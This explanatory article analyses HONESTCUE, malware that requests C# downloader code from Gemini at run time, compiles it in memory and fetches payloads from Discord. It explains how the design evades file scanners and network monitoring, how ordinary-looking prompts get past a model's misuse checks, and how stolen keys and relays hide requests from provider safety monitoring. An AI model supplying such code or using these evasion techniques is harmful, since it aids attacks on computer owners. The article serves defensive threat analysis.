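# HONESTCUE and malware that calls the Gemini API while it runs

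## How do malware downloaders, antivirus signatures and AI model APIs work?

HONESTCUE is experimental malware that contacts Google's Gemini model while it runs and receives program code for its own next step. Gemini is a large language model (LLM), an AI model that answers written requests with text or code. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), the Google team that tracks attackers, first saw samples in September 2025 and described them publicly in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (12 February 2026). HONESTCUE drew attention because part of its working code is missing from the file that a virus scanner would examine, and a legitimate commercial service supplies that part on request. GTIG thinks the developer probably chose this design to frustrate both file scanners and network monitoring.

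### Attacks in stages

Microsoft defines malware as applications or code that compromise user security. Its categories of malware include downloaders, which need an internet connection to fetch other malware, and droppers, which install other malware that they typically carry inside themselves.

Attackers often split an attack between several programs in this way. *Ingress Tool Transfer*, from MITRE's public catalogue of attack techniques, lists many groups that brought in more tools after first gaining access to a system. The FBI alert *Update on Government of Iran Cyber Actors’ Deployment of Telegram C2* describes a staged attack using malware called HEAVYGRAM. The bureau attributes the malware to hackers working for Iran's intelligence ministry, who aimed it at dissidents and journalists. One stage 1 program posed as Pictory Premium, an AI video generator, and showed a login window and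 a page of subscription offers. While the victim looked at these, the program wrote an encoded archive to disk. When the victim clicked a "buy" or "free trial" button, the program opened the real Pictory checkout page in a browser and unpacked the archive, which contained the stage 2 program, an implant meant to stay on the machine.

A downloader needs very little code, just enough to hold an address, fetch what is there, and run it. Ordinary installers and update programs do the same three things. The code that steals passwords or encrypts files is stored on a server, where the attacker can replace or remove it without changing the downloader. An analyst who has only the downloader may therefore learn how an attack begins but never learn its purpose.

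HONESTCUE has one more layer than this. Its first program obtains a second stage from Gemini, and the second stage downloads and starts the final payload, which is the malware the attacker wants on the machine. Sources use these terms differently, and usage varies even within GTIG's report. Its summary uses "second-stage" for the downloaded malware. Here, "second stage" always means the code that Gemini writes, and "final payload" means the malware that this code downloads.

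### What a file, a running program and its traffic reveal

Security products can examine a program's file, its actions or its network traffic. TideClock, an invented and harmless program that displays the tides for a seaside town, illustrates the difference between these. When it starts, it downloads a small chart-drawing program from its maker's website, saves it in a temporary folder and launches it. A malware downloader follows the same basic steps.

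**Static detection** means judging a file by its contents, without running it. A scanner that opens TideClock's file finds the maker's web address, the names of the system functions for downloading and for starting programs, and perhaps a digital signature identifying the publisher. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the whole file, and looks for it in a list of known malware. It also checks the contents for antivirus signatures, which are patterns that analysts have extracted from known malware and are unrelated to the publisher's digital signature. TideClock matches neither the list nor the antivirus signatures, so it passes.

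The method is quick and works before any harm is done, but it depends on samples of earlier malware. Microsoft acknowledges that there is generally a delay before new malware is identified, and its warnings about unfamiliar programs do not block them. *Living Off the LLM* (Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, describes polymorphic malware, which rewrites parts of its own code as it spreads and so avoids matching fixed patterns. Scanners are also limited to the code in the file, and TideClock's file does not contain its chart-drawing program.

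**Behavioural detection** means judging a program by what it does when it runs. A security product detects TideClock opening a connection, writing a file to the temporary folder and starting that file as a new program. None of these actions is suspicious alone, so the product has to consider their sequence and context, including whether TideClock does the same every day and what the new program does next. Oesch and colleagues say that unusual behaviour such as unexpected logins, attempts to gain higher privileges and uncommon commands should raise an alert, but warn that such indicators are not foolproof. Many products also run suspect files in a sandbox, which is an isolated machine, and record what the files do. The drawbacks of behavioural detection are that the program must run somewhere first and that harmless programs like TideClock can look much like downloaders.

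**Network detection** means judging a program by its traffic. A monitor at the edge of an office network records one computer looking up the address of TideClock's maker, opening an encrypted connection and receiving a few hundred kilobytes. Unless the organisation decrypts its own traffic, the monitor cannot read that data and has to rely on the destination's reputation, the timing and the volume. TideClock, with its little-known website, may therefore look more suspicious than malware that connects only to a well-known company. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) found that attackers were increasingly blending their activity into trusted services and legitimate tools, and called behavioural detection essential for that reason.

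Commercial products combine all of these methods. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an installer that posed as a recipe finder and reached more than 50 organisations. Its digital signature made it look legitimate, which at first suppressed static detection. It then drew suspicion because few other computers in the same organisation ran software from that signer, and because the file's contents were almost perfectly random, which suggests packed or encrypted code. A sandbox run confirmed that the installer was malicious. Unit 42 classes both warning signs as behavioural analytics, although randomness is a property of the file, so products don't separate the methods as neatly as the definitions do.

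**Fileless execution** means running code from memory without saving it to disk first. If TideClock loaded its chart-drawing program straight into memory, a scanner that checks files on disk would have no second file to scan. The download would still cross the network, and a behavioural product could still observe the program's actions. Oesch and colleagues describe an earlier demonstration by HYAS Labs of a keylogger (a program that records keystrokes) that obtained some of its functions from OpenAI's model at run time and kept them only in memory. They also note that it was vulnerable because it depended on a remote service, and a defender could block the connection. "Fileless" usually describes only one step of an attack, since a program must already be running to load code into memory.

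### How a program calls a model

Most people use an LLM by typing into a chat window. A program instead sends requests through a model API (application programming interface). Suppose the maker of a program called TideClock wants it to show a one-sentence summary of the day's tides. The maker opens an account with a model provider and receives an API key, a secret string that identifies the account behind each request. The maker then writes a prompt into TideClock's code, asking for a short summary of the figures that follow. The program sends this hard-coded prompt without anyone typing it.

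When TideClock runs, it sends the key, the prompt and the name of the chosen model to the provider's web address in an HTTP POST request, the standard web message for submitting data. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (11 May 2026) gives Gemini's address as generativelanguage.googleapis.com in its analysis of PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor that also uses Gemini. The provider replies with structured text, commonly in a format called JSON, and TideClock extracts the sentence and displays it.

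The model does nothing more after returning that text, and the program that receives it determines what happens next. TideClock shows the reply on the screen, but a different program could treat the reply as source code, turn it into a form the computer can run, and run it.

The provider can link the API key in each request to an account and store the prompt, the reply, the time and the sender's network address. Oesch and colleagues recommend that organisations running their own LLMs record similar data: prompts, responses, user identities, timestamps and session details. GTIG's reports do not list what Google keeps for each Gemini request, but they show that Google can study prompts in bulk and in detail. Google identified more than 100,000 prompts in a single campaign to copy Gemini's reasoning ability. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (5 November 2025) describes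 an Iranian group that asked Gemini for help with a script that still contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key. Google used both to disrupt the group's operation.

An API key identifies an account, though, and the account may belong to a victim. GTIG described a black market in stolen keys, which attackers take from poorly secured open-source AI tools while the owners pay for the usage. Relay services also obscure the records by pooling many accounts behind one address. GTIG warned that these services can hide an individual customer's pattern of requests from the provider's safety monitoring.

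### Help beforehand and calls at run time

Attackers mostly use LLMs as other people do, for research and troubleshooting, according to GTIG's May 2026 report. In August 2025, for example, the Chinese state-backed group APT41 used Gemini to help with code for several of its tools. Unit 42 cites FunkSec, a ransomware family (malware that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment) that several researchers believe an LLM helped write. Its developer compiled seven versions between 1 and 6 January 2025, which Unit 42 takes as a sign of AI assistance.

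In cases like these, the developer uses the model only before the attack starts. The finished file contains all of its code and never contacts a model, so a scanner can treat it like any other file. Any records the model provider holds cover only the developer's use of the model, perhaps weeks before the attack.

In November 2025, GTIG reported that it had identified, for the first time, malware families that call an AI model while they run. It named PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL as examples and called the technique "just-in-time" AI. HONESTCUE uses a variety called run-time code generation, in which the malware obtains program code from a model during execution. The request comes from the infected computer, so the victim's network monitoring may detect it. It also reaches the provider during the attack, when refusing the request or disabling the account could still stop the next step.

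General statements about "AI malware" often don't distinguish malware written with AI from malware that calls a model while it runs. Unit 42 concluded that AI "changes how the code is authored, not how it executes". That is a fair description of FunkSec, but it fits less well when a program has to wait for a model to send the code. Unit 42's data on customers' computers also ends in June 2025, three months before GTIG first saw HONESTCUE.

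### GTIG, VirusTotal and two status labels

GTIG investigates threats to Google, its users and its customers. Its May 2026 report drew on Gemini, the group's own research, and investigations by Mandiant, the Google business that companies call in after a break-in. Gemini's records show the prompts sent from an account. Mandiant's investigators see what attackers did inside a victim's network, and malware samples show what a program can do, whether or not anyone has used it.

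None of these sources gives a full view of attackers who use other companies' models. PROMPTSTEAL, for instance, sent its requests to Qwen, a Chinese model, through the hosting platform Hugging Face, where Google has no account records to search. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (16 November 2026) covers misuse of both Gemini and non-Google tools, but for non-Google tools GTIG has to rely on malware samples and evidence from victims.

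Google is also an interested party. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) describes it as "straddling both sides of this war", since it makes Gemini and also hunts the people who abuse it. Its Gemini business gains if Gemini looks safe, while its threat intelligence business gains if attackers look formidable, so it is hard to say which way any bias would run. Outsiders cannot inspect Gemini's account records, but they can examine any malware samples they can obtain.

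Many samples come from VirusTotal, a Google-owned website where anyone can upload a file and see verdicts supplied by the makers of dozens of antivirus products. Security companies search the collection for new malware, but people also upload files for other reasons. Unit 42 found researchers publishing demonstrations and companies testing their own defences, and attackers can use the site to check whether antivirus products detect their malware. GTIG suspects that HONESTCUE's samples, which came from a single submitter, were uploaded for a similar reason.

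An upload proves only that a file exists. Unit 42 collected 405 AI-related samples from VirusTotal and other sources, and only 12 turned up on its customers' computers. Those customers have only a fraction of the world's computers, and the sample was deliberately broad, including files that merely had "ChatGPT" in their name. Still, the gap is wide enough to be a good reason not to count uploads as attacks.

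A table in GTIG's November 2025 report makes a similar distinction, labeling five malware families either "experimental" or "observed in operations". The table doesn't define these terms, but judging by the accompanying text, "observed in operations" appears to mean that GTIG has evidence of real attackers using the malware, and "experimental" that it has working or half-working code without such evidence. PROMPTFLUX is "experimental" because its developer had switched off unfinished features and GTIG saw no ability to compromise a victim's device or network. PROMPTSTEAL is "observed in operations" because GTIG identified the Russian state-backed group APT28 using it against Ukraine.

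The labels apply to the malware as a whole and don't measure how much the AI contributed. FRUITSHELL, also labelled "observed in operations", is a remote-control tool whose only listed AI feature is embedded text meant to mislead AI-based security products. HONESTCUE is not in the table, although GTIG had seen samples two months earlier. In the February 2026 report, which has no such table, GTIG discusses HONESTCUE under continuing experimentation and judges it likely to be a proof of concept, which is much closer to "experimental".

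## What did Google report about HONESTCUE, and who made it?

GTIG has not identified HONESTCUE's developer. It suspects one person or a small group with modest technical skill, probably still working on a proof of concept (a first version built to test whether an idea works). Almost everything public about the malware comes from a few paragraphs GTIG published in February 2026. GTIG mentioned HONESTCUE again in May, and part of that account contradicts the first.

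### From the first samples to publication

GTIG first saw HONESTCUE in September 2025. It had already found PROMPTFLUX, which also calls Gemini while it runs, in early June. GTIG left HONESTCUE out of its November 2025 report and did not explain the delay when it later published its findings. Perhaps it was still analysing the samples or thought them too minor to include.

GTIG described HONESTCUE on 12 February 2026 in a report that mainly covers the last quarter of 2025. It did not say when the newest sample appeared, so its assessment may describe a project that was already several months old. GTIG called proofs of concept like HONESTCUE early indicators of what attackers might do later and predicted more testing of this kind, but said that experimental techniques had not revolutionised the threat landscape.

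GTIG discussed HONESTCUE again on 11 May 2026, when it compared four malware families that use AI to avoid detection. It announced no new samples and said nothing more about who made HONESTCUE.

### The evidence about the developer

GTIG argues that one person or a small group made HONESTCUE, mainly because a single submitter uploaded many samples to VirusTotal, with small changes from one to the next. GTIG thinks this person may have been checking whether antivirus products would detect each version.

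A single submitter is weak evidence on its own, because an employee of a victim company, a researcher or an automated security tool can upload malware that someone else wrote. But a bystander would probably have only one or two finished copies. Someone who uploads many drafts probably has access to the development work, so GTIG's reading is the most natural one. It has less support on the number of people involved, because a larger team could leave the testing to one member, and any versions that the others tested privately would never have appeared on VirusTotal.

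The same pattern would fit a security researcher building a demonstration like those in Unit 42's collection. GTIG calls the developer an "adversary" and a "threat actor", and it may have unpublished evidence from Gemini's account records. The strongest sign of hostile intent in its public account is that the developer placed final payloads on Discord, a chat service. GTIG calls these payloads malware but does not identify them.

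GTIG also points to HONESTCUE's consistent, clear architecture. This is weak evidence of a single author, because several people using the same LLM to write code can also produce tidy, uniform work. Frequent small revisions are also ambiguous because they may reflect AI assistance, as Unit 42 suspected with FunkSec. GTIG does not say whether an LLM helped write HONESTCUE's own code, as opposed to the second stage.

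GTIG credits the developers with "a modicum of technical expertise" and bases this low estimate on their use of Discord. HONESTCUE's developer tested payload delivery through Discord's content delivery network (CDN), a set of servers that stores the files users share and delivers them quickly to many places. GTIG also mentions "the submission of Discord Bots", programs that act automatically in Discord chats. It does not explain the phrase, but it most likely means that the same person uploaded such bots to VirusTotal. Bots are a common hobby project, so they give the estimate some support.

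The use of Discord for hosting is weaker evidence that the developer was inexperienced. A beginner might choose Discord because it is free and easy to use, but an experienced attacker might also choose it because traffic to a well-known service attracts little attention. GTIG makes this point about traffic elsewhere in the same report, when discussing COINBAIT, a phishing kit that imitated a cryptocurrency exchange.

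The uploads to VirusTotal may be a better sign of the developer's level of experience than the use of Discord, although GTIG does not make this argument. Security companies search VirusTotal, so testing drafts there risks exposing the malware before it is used. A careful attacker would test in private, but HONESTCUE's developer either didn't know about this risk or didn't mind it.

GTIG has not linked HONESTCUE to any existing "cluster", its term for a set of activity that appears to have the same people behind it. For COINBAIT, GTIG found direct overlaps in infrastructure and domains that it had already attributed, and it concluded with high confidence that part of the activity overlapped with UNC5356, a financially motivated cluster. The published description of HONESTCUE offers much less to compare. The malware contacts Gemini and downloads payloads from services like Discord, and huge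 numbers of innocent people use both. A known group could run a small side project this way without leaving any overlap for GTIG to find, so the lack of a match doesn't rule out a known group, though it gives no reason to suspect one.

GTIG also doesn't suggest a motive for HONESTCUE. It suggested one for PROMPTFLUX, whose developer is also unknown, because it thought the malware's file names resembled lures used by financially motivated attackers. It reported no file names or lures for HONESTCUE.

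GTIG also based its judgement that HONESTCUE is a proof of concept on different evidence from its similar judgement about PROMPTFLUX. For PROMPTFLUX, GTIG cited switched-off features and a limit on the number of calls to Gemini. For HONESTCUE, it cited the steady progression of the samples and listed no missing features. The chain it described is complete, from the request to Gemini through to the final payload. One of the three example prompts that GTIG published does fit an early stage of work, because it asks only for a program that displays a greeting, which is a typical first test. "Proof of concept" is thus a judgement about what the developer was doing with HONESTCUE and does not mean that the malware could not infect a computer.

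GTIG's wording reflects some of this uncertainty. GTIG says the evidence "strongly suggests" a single actor or small group, but calls it only "likely" that this actor is at the proof-of-concept stage. It gives neither judgement a formal confidence level, although it did give one for COINBAIT. The conclusion about a single actor or small group looks reasonably well supported, but the estimate of skill less so.

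### State-backed groups in the headlines

GTIG does not attribute HONESTCUE to any country or to any of the government-backed groups in its February report. Readers could easily assume otherwise, because most of the attackers named in the report work for China, Iran or North Korea, and GTIG describes in detail how they used Gemini for research, phishing and programming. HONESTCUE appears in a separate part of the report, about experiments with AI-enabled malware.

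Several news outlets made the confusion more likely with headlines about state hackers. The Record's *Nation-state hackers ramping up use of Gemini for target reconnaissance, malware coding* does report that GTIG had found no link to known clusters, and it quotes the reasoning about the single submitter. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* explains HONESTCUE's technique but does not mention that the developer is unknown or that the malware is probably a proof of concept.

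The Hacker News (2026) left out both points too. It introduced HONESTCUE shortly after a list of six hacking groups, five of them from China or Iran. An SC Media brief followed a similar order and added that HONESTCUE had been using Gemini "to facilitate compromise", although GTIG reported no compromise of any computer or network.

SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026) made the strongest claim about use in live attacks. HONESTCUE is its only named example of malware that calls Gemini, and GTIG described no live attack that used HONESTCUE.

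ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* opens with state-backed groups but correctly reports that GTIG suspects a single actor or small group who is still testing. It slightly changes the finding by saying that nobody had linked the malware to specific attack campaigns. GTIG's statement was about clusters, and an unknown developer could run a campaign without belonging to any cluster that GTIG tracks.

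SiliconANGLE also quoted Ilia Kolochenko, chief executive of the security company ImmuniWeb. He called the report "poorly orchestrated PR" for Google's AI and objected to sensational conclusions about what generative AI can do for hackers. Google's commercial interest is a fair reason for caution, but the second objection applies more to the headlines than to GTIG's account of HONESTCUE. GTIG describes a developer of limited skill and claims no breakthrough.

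### The contradiction in Google's May report

In February GTIG wrote that HONESTCUE prompts Gemini to write its second stage in C#. GTIG contrasted this with PROMPTFLUX, which uses Gemini to rewrite itself.

In May GTIG gave a different description, saying that HONESTCUE requests "specific VBScript obfuscation and evasion techniques" from Gemini so that it can modify itself. VBScript is an older Windows scripting language, and obfuscation means making code hard to read or recognise. A table just above that passage gives a third description, listing HONESTCUE under "Evasion Payload Generation" and PROMPTFLUX under "Dynamic Modification".

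| GTIG report | Malware | What it requests from Gemini | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | PROMPTFLUX | VBScript | Rewriting its own code |
| February 2026 | HONESTCUE | C# | Downloading and starting another program |
| May 2026, text | HONESTCUE | VBScript | Rewriting its own code |
| May 2026, table | HONESTCUE | Language not given | Generating a payload for evasion |

The most likely explanation is an editing mistake. The May description of HONESTCUE repeats, almost word for word, a sentence GTIG wrote about PROMPTFLUX in November. The main change is that the May version drops "likely" before the claim about evading signatures. Someone condensing the two earlier reports into one sentence could easily have attached PROMPTFLUX's description to HONESTCUE.

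The May description seems not to reflect a new version of HONESTCUE that rewrites itself in VBScript, though such a change since February is possible. GTIG introduced the description as a reminder of what it had highlighted in earlier reports, and it cited no new samples. An appendix to the May report also gives PROMPTFLUX, not HONESTCUE, as its example of malware that alters its own code to vary its file signature.

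The details GTIG has published clearly support its February report. All three example prompts in that report are for generating C# code, and GTIG named the Windows component that turns the code into a running program. It has published nothing comparable for a VBScript version. Defenders who relied on the May text would look for self-rewriting scripts and could miss a program that compiles C# in memory.

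The May report had no correction as of June 2026. GTIG has since published two more reports in the series, on 8 September and 16 November 2026. Anyone relying on the May wording can check them for a later statement.

### What Google has not published

GTIG names no victims of HONESTCUE. It does not say that there were none, but it thought the malware was probably at the proof-of-concept stage, which suggests that it knew of none. It also says only that there were "many" samples. The number matters because the argument about the developer depends on a long series of small changes, and ten samples would support it much less than two hundred.

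GTIG also did not name the Gemini model that HONESTCUE calls. It did name the model for PROMPTFLUX, and noted that the developer had chosen a label that always pointed to the latest stable release, so the malware would be more likely to keep working when older models were retired. Without the same information about HONESTCUE, outsiders cannot repeat its requests on the model the developer used, or tell whether its samples would still get an answer from Gemini today.

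GTIG has not said where HONESTCUE's API keys came from. The developer may have opened an ordinary account, used a free allowance or stolen somebody else's key. If the developer opened an account, it could hold clues to their identity. GTIG has said more about two other pieces of malware, reporting that PROMPTFLUX contained a hard-coded key and that PROMPTSTEAL probably used stolen ones.

It is also unclear what Google did about HONESTCUE. In the February report, GTIG says that Google disabled the assets associated with the activity of nearly every state-backed group, and it said the same about PROMPTFLUX in November. The report's passage on HONESTCUE has no such statement and no section on mitigations. In an announcement of the report, Google (2026) said that it had disabled associated accounts and strengthened its security controls and Gemini models against misuse. Those measures may have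 covered HONESTCUE, but Google described them only in general terms. Steve Miller, who leads GTIG's work on AI threats, told The Hacker News that Gemini was getting better at recognising attackers who adopt a false persona, but the HONESTCUE prompts that GTIG published do not use one.

GTIG published a collection of indicators of compromise that is free to users who register with Google. These indicators are details, such as file hashes and network addresses, that help defenders search for an attack. GTIG says the collection covers activity from the whole report, but does not specify in the article which indicators, if any, belong to HONESTCUE.

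No independent analysis of the HONESTCUE samples appears to be public. The press articles rely on GTIG's description, and Kolochenko criticized the report as a whole. The Record wrote that GTIG had confirmed earlier research by the security company Cato Networks, which found criminals experimenting with malware that has an LLM built into the attack. The article did not say that Cato had examined HONESTCUE.

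Organisations outside Google have published their own findings on two similar malware families. The security company ESET identified PROMPTSPY before GTIG analysed it, and Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported on PROMPTSTEAL under the name LAMEHUG. Another company could have described HONESTCUE's files under a different name without anyone publicly connecting the two. Until such a report appears, GTIG is the only source for what the samples contain and for the upload pattern behind its view of the developer.

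## How does HONESTCUE turn a prompt into running code?

HONESTCUE's original program contains a written request for code, but not the code itself. GTIG described what happens when the program runs in a single paragraph of its February report, and published three of the prompts. The full chain has five steps:

1. The original program sends a hard-coded prompt to Gemini through the model API.
2. Gemini replies with the source code of a small program, the second stage, in the programming language C#.
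3. A legitimate Microsoft component compiles that source code, and the result runs in memory.
4. The second stage downloads the final payload, in some cases from Discord's content delivery network.
5. The second stage starts the final payload.

Gemini is used only in the second step. It does not select a victim or have access to the infected computer, and nothing in GTIG's account suggests that it writes the final payload.

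### From source code to a running program

C# source code is text that a computer cannot run until a compiler has translated it. PROMPTFLUX avoids this step because it is written in VBScript, which Windows can run directly from text. HONESTCUE needs a compiler on the victim's computer and uses one that Microsoft provides.

The component is CSharpCodeProvider, part of Microsoft's .NET Framework, which runs programs written in C# and related languages. Microsoft's *CSharpCodeProvider Class* describes it as a way for a program to use the C# compiler. The program can pass the compiler source code in a file or as a string already in memory, such as a reply from a web service. The compiler then produces either a finished program or a list of errors.

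Legitimate software also has reasons to compile code at run time. *Abuse of .NET features for compiling malicious programs*, an analysis by Victor and Fernandez for the security company Trend Micro, explains that this lets a program update itself or load new modules without restarting. It also points out that the .NET Framework is built into Windows. HONESTCUE therefore doesn't have to bring its own compiler, and the presence of the .NET compiler on a computer isn't evidence of malware.

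HONESTCUE, as GTIG describes it, is in practice Windows malware because of the provider it uses to compile code. GTIG doesn't name an operating system, but Microsoft warns that the provider's compiling methods don't work on .NET Core or on .NET 5 and later, the newer versions of .NET that also run on Linux and macOS.

GTIG says that the "fileless secondary stage" takes the source code from Gemini and compiles it. If the second stage is the code that Gemini writes, this can't be literally true, because that code can't run until something else has compiled it. Most likely, the original program does the compiling and GTIG was using "secondary stage" to mean this whole phase of the attack. There could also be a separate component in between that GTIG's short description leaves out.

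GTIG also doesn't report how often the code in Gemini's replies compiled correctly, or whether HONESTCUE tries again when it doesn't. An LLM sometimes adds an explanation to its code or makes a mistake in it, and either can stop the code from compiling. A malware developer can compile an ordinary downloader once and test it before using it, but HONESTCUE needs a fresh reply to compile correctly on the victim's computer.

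### Earlier malware that compiled its code on arrival

Attackers were compiling code on victims' computers well before they could ask a model to write it. MITRE ATT&CK's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2020) lists the practice as "Compile After Delivery" and explains that source code may evade protections focused on compiled programs because it is text. In one example that closely resembles HONESTCUE, the Gamaredon Group, a Russian espionage group, compiled a downloader on the infected system with the same CSharpCodeProvider that HONESTCUE uses. Another example is FoggyWeb, a backdoor for Microsoft login servers that can compile and run source code the attacker sends in a web request.

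Victor and Fernandez traced the process in a version of LokiBot that posed as a game launcher. The fake installer put a file of C# source code and a small .NET program in the victim's pictures folder. The .NET program used CSharpCodeProvider to compile the source code into a library and then called the library's main function. The library decrypted its own contents and loaded another program, which led to the installation of the payload. The payload was a backdoor in some of the samples they studied and spyware in others.

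LokiBot's installer contained all of its source code, so an analyst with the installer could work through the code even though most of it was scrambled or encrypted. HONESTCUE's original file doesn't contain the second-stage source code. An analyst who has only that file can send the prompt to Gemini, but the reply may differ from the one an infected computer received.

HONESTCUE is new only in that a commercial model writes the source code on request, whereas Gamaredon and LokiBot's operators had to supply their own. Compiling on the victim's computer, using this component and running the result from memory are all older techniques.

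### The three prompts

The first prompt that GTIG published is a request for a C# program that only displays a short greeting. The second is a request for a program that downloads data from a web address, saves it as a temporary file and starts that file as a new process. The third is a request for a program that downloads data and runs it from memory without writing any files.

Read in this order, they look like the work of someone building a program in small steps. The greeting is harmless, but it appears only if the request reaches Gemini, the reply contains usable code, and the compiler accepts that code. A developer who sees the greeting knows that most of the chain works and can add the download. The simplest way to run the download is to save it to a file and open it. Running it from memory takes more care but leaves less for a file scanner to find.

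The wording of the prompts supports the same conclusion. The greeting prompt is a polite question, like something a person would type into a chat window. The two download prompts are instructions, and both give the generated program the same name, which refers to a second stage. The in-memory prompt also forbids writing to disk, which appears to correct the earlier version.

GTIG does not confirm this order. It calls each prompt an "example", gives no dates, and does not say which samples contained which prompt. It does report an "iterative progression" across the samples, which fits a sequence, but the two download prompts could also have been alternatives that the developer meant to keep. GTIG calls HONESTCUE a "framework", which suggests interchangeable parts. Having both versions would also be useful, because the in-memory prompt treats the download as a .NET program and would fail with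 most other kinds of malware, while the version that saves a file has no such restriction.

If some samples contained only the greeting prompt, they would have displayed a message and stopped. They would still count among the "many" that GTIG examined, so there would be fewer working downloaders than HONESTCUE samples.

Both download prompts in GTIG's examples specify the steps and name the .NET functions that the code should use, so they leave Gemini little to design. Anyone able to write such a prompt could probably have written the program too, since it would be only a few lines long. Because each prompt describes an ordinary programming task, GTIG thinks a model would be unlikely to recognise it as malicious in isolation.

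### The final payload and Discord

Any theft, spying or damage would come from the final payload, which GTIG has not identified.

GTIG named Discord's content delivery network as one place where the developer hosted final payloads. Each file there has its own web address. An attacker can put that address in an email, a chat message or a website, according to Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group. HONESTCUE's second stage needs the address to fetch the file, which it does without anyone clicking a link.

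Talos notes that attackers like these addresses because organisations are unlikely to block the domain. Blocking it would also cut off access to pictures and documents people share for ordinary reasons.

Check Point Research's *From Trust to Threat* (2025) describes a campaign that relied on the same advantage a few months before GTIG first saw HONESTCUE. The attackers took over expired Discord invitation links and used them to send people to malicious servers. They delivered all of their malware through Discord, GitHub, Bitbucket and Pastebin, and also sent stolen data out through trusted services. Check Point found that this helped the operation blend into normal traffic. The malware included AsyncRAT, a remote-control tool, and a modified program for stealing from cryptocurrency wallets.

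It is unclear how HONESTCUE's second stage gets the payload's address. The prompt that saves a file refers to an address without giving one, and the in-memory prompt has empty quotation marks where the address should be. GTIG may have removed the addresses before publication, the original program may insert one just before it sends the prompt, or the prompts may come from unfinished samples. This matters to investigators because an address in the prompt would pass through Google's systems.

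### What is stored where

The table groups the parts of the attack by where they come from. The contents listed for the original file are partly inferred from the steps GTIG describes, because GTIG has not published the program.

| Source | What it supplies | What GTIG does not specify |
|---|---|---|
| Original file | The hard-coded prompt, and the code that contacts Gemini and has the reply compiled and run | How the file reaches a computer, where it keeps the API key, and whether the prompt is stored as readable text |
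| Gemini | C# source code for the second stage | Which model replies, how much the code varies between runs, and what happens if it does not compile |
| Payload host, such as Discord's network | The final payload | What the payload does, which other hosts the developer used, and how the second stage gets the address |

HONESTCUE's original file contains the prompt but not the second-stage code. Suppose the maker of TideClock, the invented tide program, removed the code that downloads the chart-drawing program and had TideClock request that code from Gemini each time it started. Someone who opened TideClock's file would then find a plain English request for the download code instead of the code itself.

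HONESTCUE's download prompts also remain in the file, and they name the .NET functions for the job. These names appear as words in a request instead of as instructions to the computer. An analyst who finds the prompt can learn what the second stage is supposed to do without a reply from Gemini. The final payload remains unknown, as it would with an ordinary downloader.

### Does HONESTCUE leave files on the disk?

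GTIG says that compiling and running the code in memory "leaves no payload artifacts on the disk", meaning no files or other remains that an investigator could find later. This seems to conflict with GTIG's second example, a prompt for code that saves the download as a temporary file.

The conflict mostly disappears if "payload" in that sentence means the second stage. GTIG is describing what happens to the C# code from Gemini, and its next sentence uses a different term, "final payloads", for the malware on Discord. On this reading, GTIG claims only that the compiled second stage never becomes a lasting file, which can be true of both download prompts because they differ in what happens to the final payload.

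| Prompt | Second stage | Final payload |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting | Runs in memory | None |
| Save to a temporary file | Runs in memory | Saved to disk, then started |
| Keep in memory | Runs in memory | Runs in memory |

With the second prompt, the malware that matters most to the victim reaches the disk, where a file scanner can examine it. GTIG does not mention a step that deletes it afterwards, and the prompt does not include one.

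ITPro wrote more broadly that the code from Gemini runs the secondary malware directly in memory, so HONESTCUE infects computers without leaving artefacts on the disk. This is accurate for the third prompt but not the second. The mistake is easy to make because GTIG uses "payload" for two different things.

Microsoft's *Generating Source Code and Compiling a Program from a CodeDOM Graph* shows an option that controls whether the compiler saves its result as a physical file or keeps it in memory. HONESTCUE presumably uses the in-memory option. But even with that option, Microsoft's *CodeCompiler.cs*, the .NET Framework's general compiler source code, writes temporary files during compilation and then deletes them. Apart from those files, "fileless" fits the second stage and, in the version that keeps the download in memory, the final payload.

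### Two kinds of detection

GTIG thinks the design is probably meant to evade both static and network detection. It doesn't explain which part is meant to evade which, but the chain allows a reasonable guess.

HONESTCUE's main protection against static detection is that the original file doesn't contain the second-stage code, because Gemini hasn't written it yet when a scanner opens the file. The second stage also runs from memory, and the in-memory prompt keeps the final payload in memory too. The second prompt does not, so if the developer was trying to evade file scanners from the start, some versions were less suited to this than others.

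HONESTCUE's main measure against network detection is its choice of destinations. It connects to Google for the second stage and, in the cases GTIG saw, to Discord for the final payload, so a monitor that judges traffic mainly by reputation is unlikely to flag either connection.

Gemini contributes less to this second aim than GTIG's wording might suggest. The attackers in Check Point's campaign hid among trusted services without asking a model to write their code, and an ordinary downloader could fetch the same file from Discord. HONESTCUE also has to connect to Gemini, which an ordinary downloader would not. The address is reputable, but the connection is one more event for a monitor to record, and it may stand out on a computer where nothing else uses Gemini. The case for static evasion is stronger, because the model removes something that a scanner could otherwise have read.

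## Why could Gemini treat the prompts as harmless, and what can Google stop?

Each time HONESTCUE runs, it has to request part of its code from Google, which gives Google a chance to refuse the request or close the account behind it. But in February, GTIG called the use of a fixed prompt "not malicious in its own right" and thought the prompt would probably not count as malicious without context about the malware. If that is right, Google has to find that context outside the wording of a single request.

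### The same request from an installer and from malware

Installers and update programs also download files and start them, so programmers have innocent reasons to ask for code that does this. A programmer working on TideClock, the invented tide program, might ask Gemini for code that downloads the chart-drawing program, saves it and starts it. One of HONESTCUE's prompts describes the same job, and Gemini could correctly give both the same answer. The harm comes from the downloaded file and from running it without the computer owner's consent, and neither fact is in the prompt.

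The argument is stronger for some of the published prompts than for others. The request for a greeting is harmless, and the request for a program that saves and runs a downloaded file is routine. Fewer programs need to run downloaded code from memory without leaving files, so that request is more suspicious. It still has innocent explanations, such as software that loads add-on modules or a security team testing its own defences. GTIG does not distinguish between the prompts in this way.

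GTIG's statement is also a judgement, not a test result. GTIG did not publish how often Gemini answers these prompts or how Google's safety systems score them. It does say that HONESTCUE receives C# code in reply, so Gemini presumably answered at least some of the prompts.

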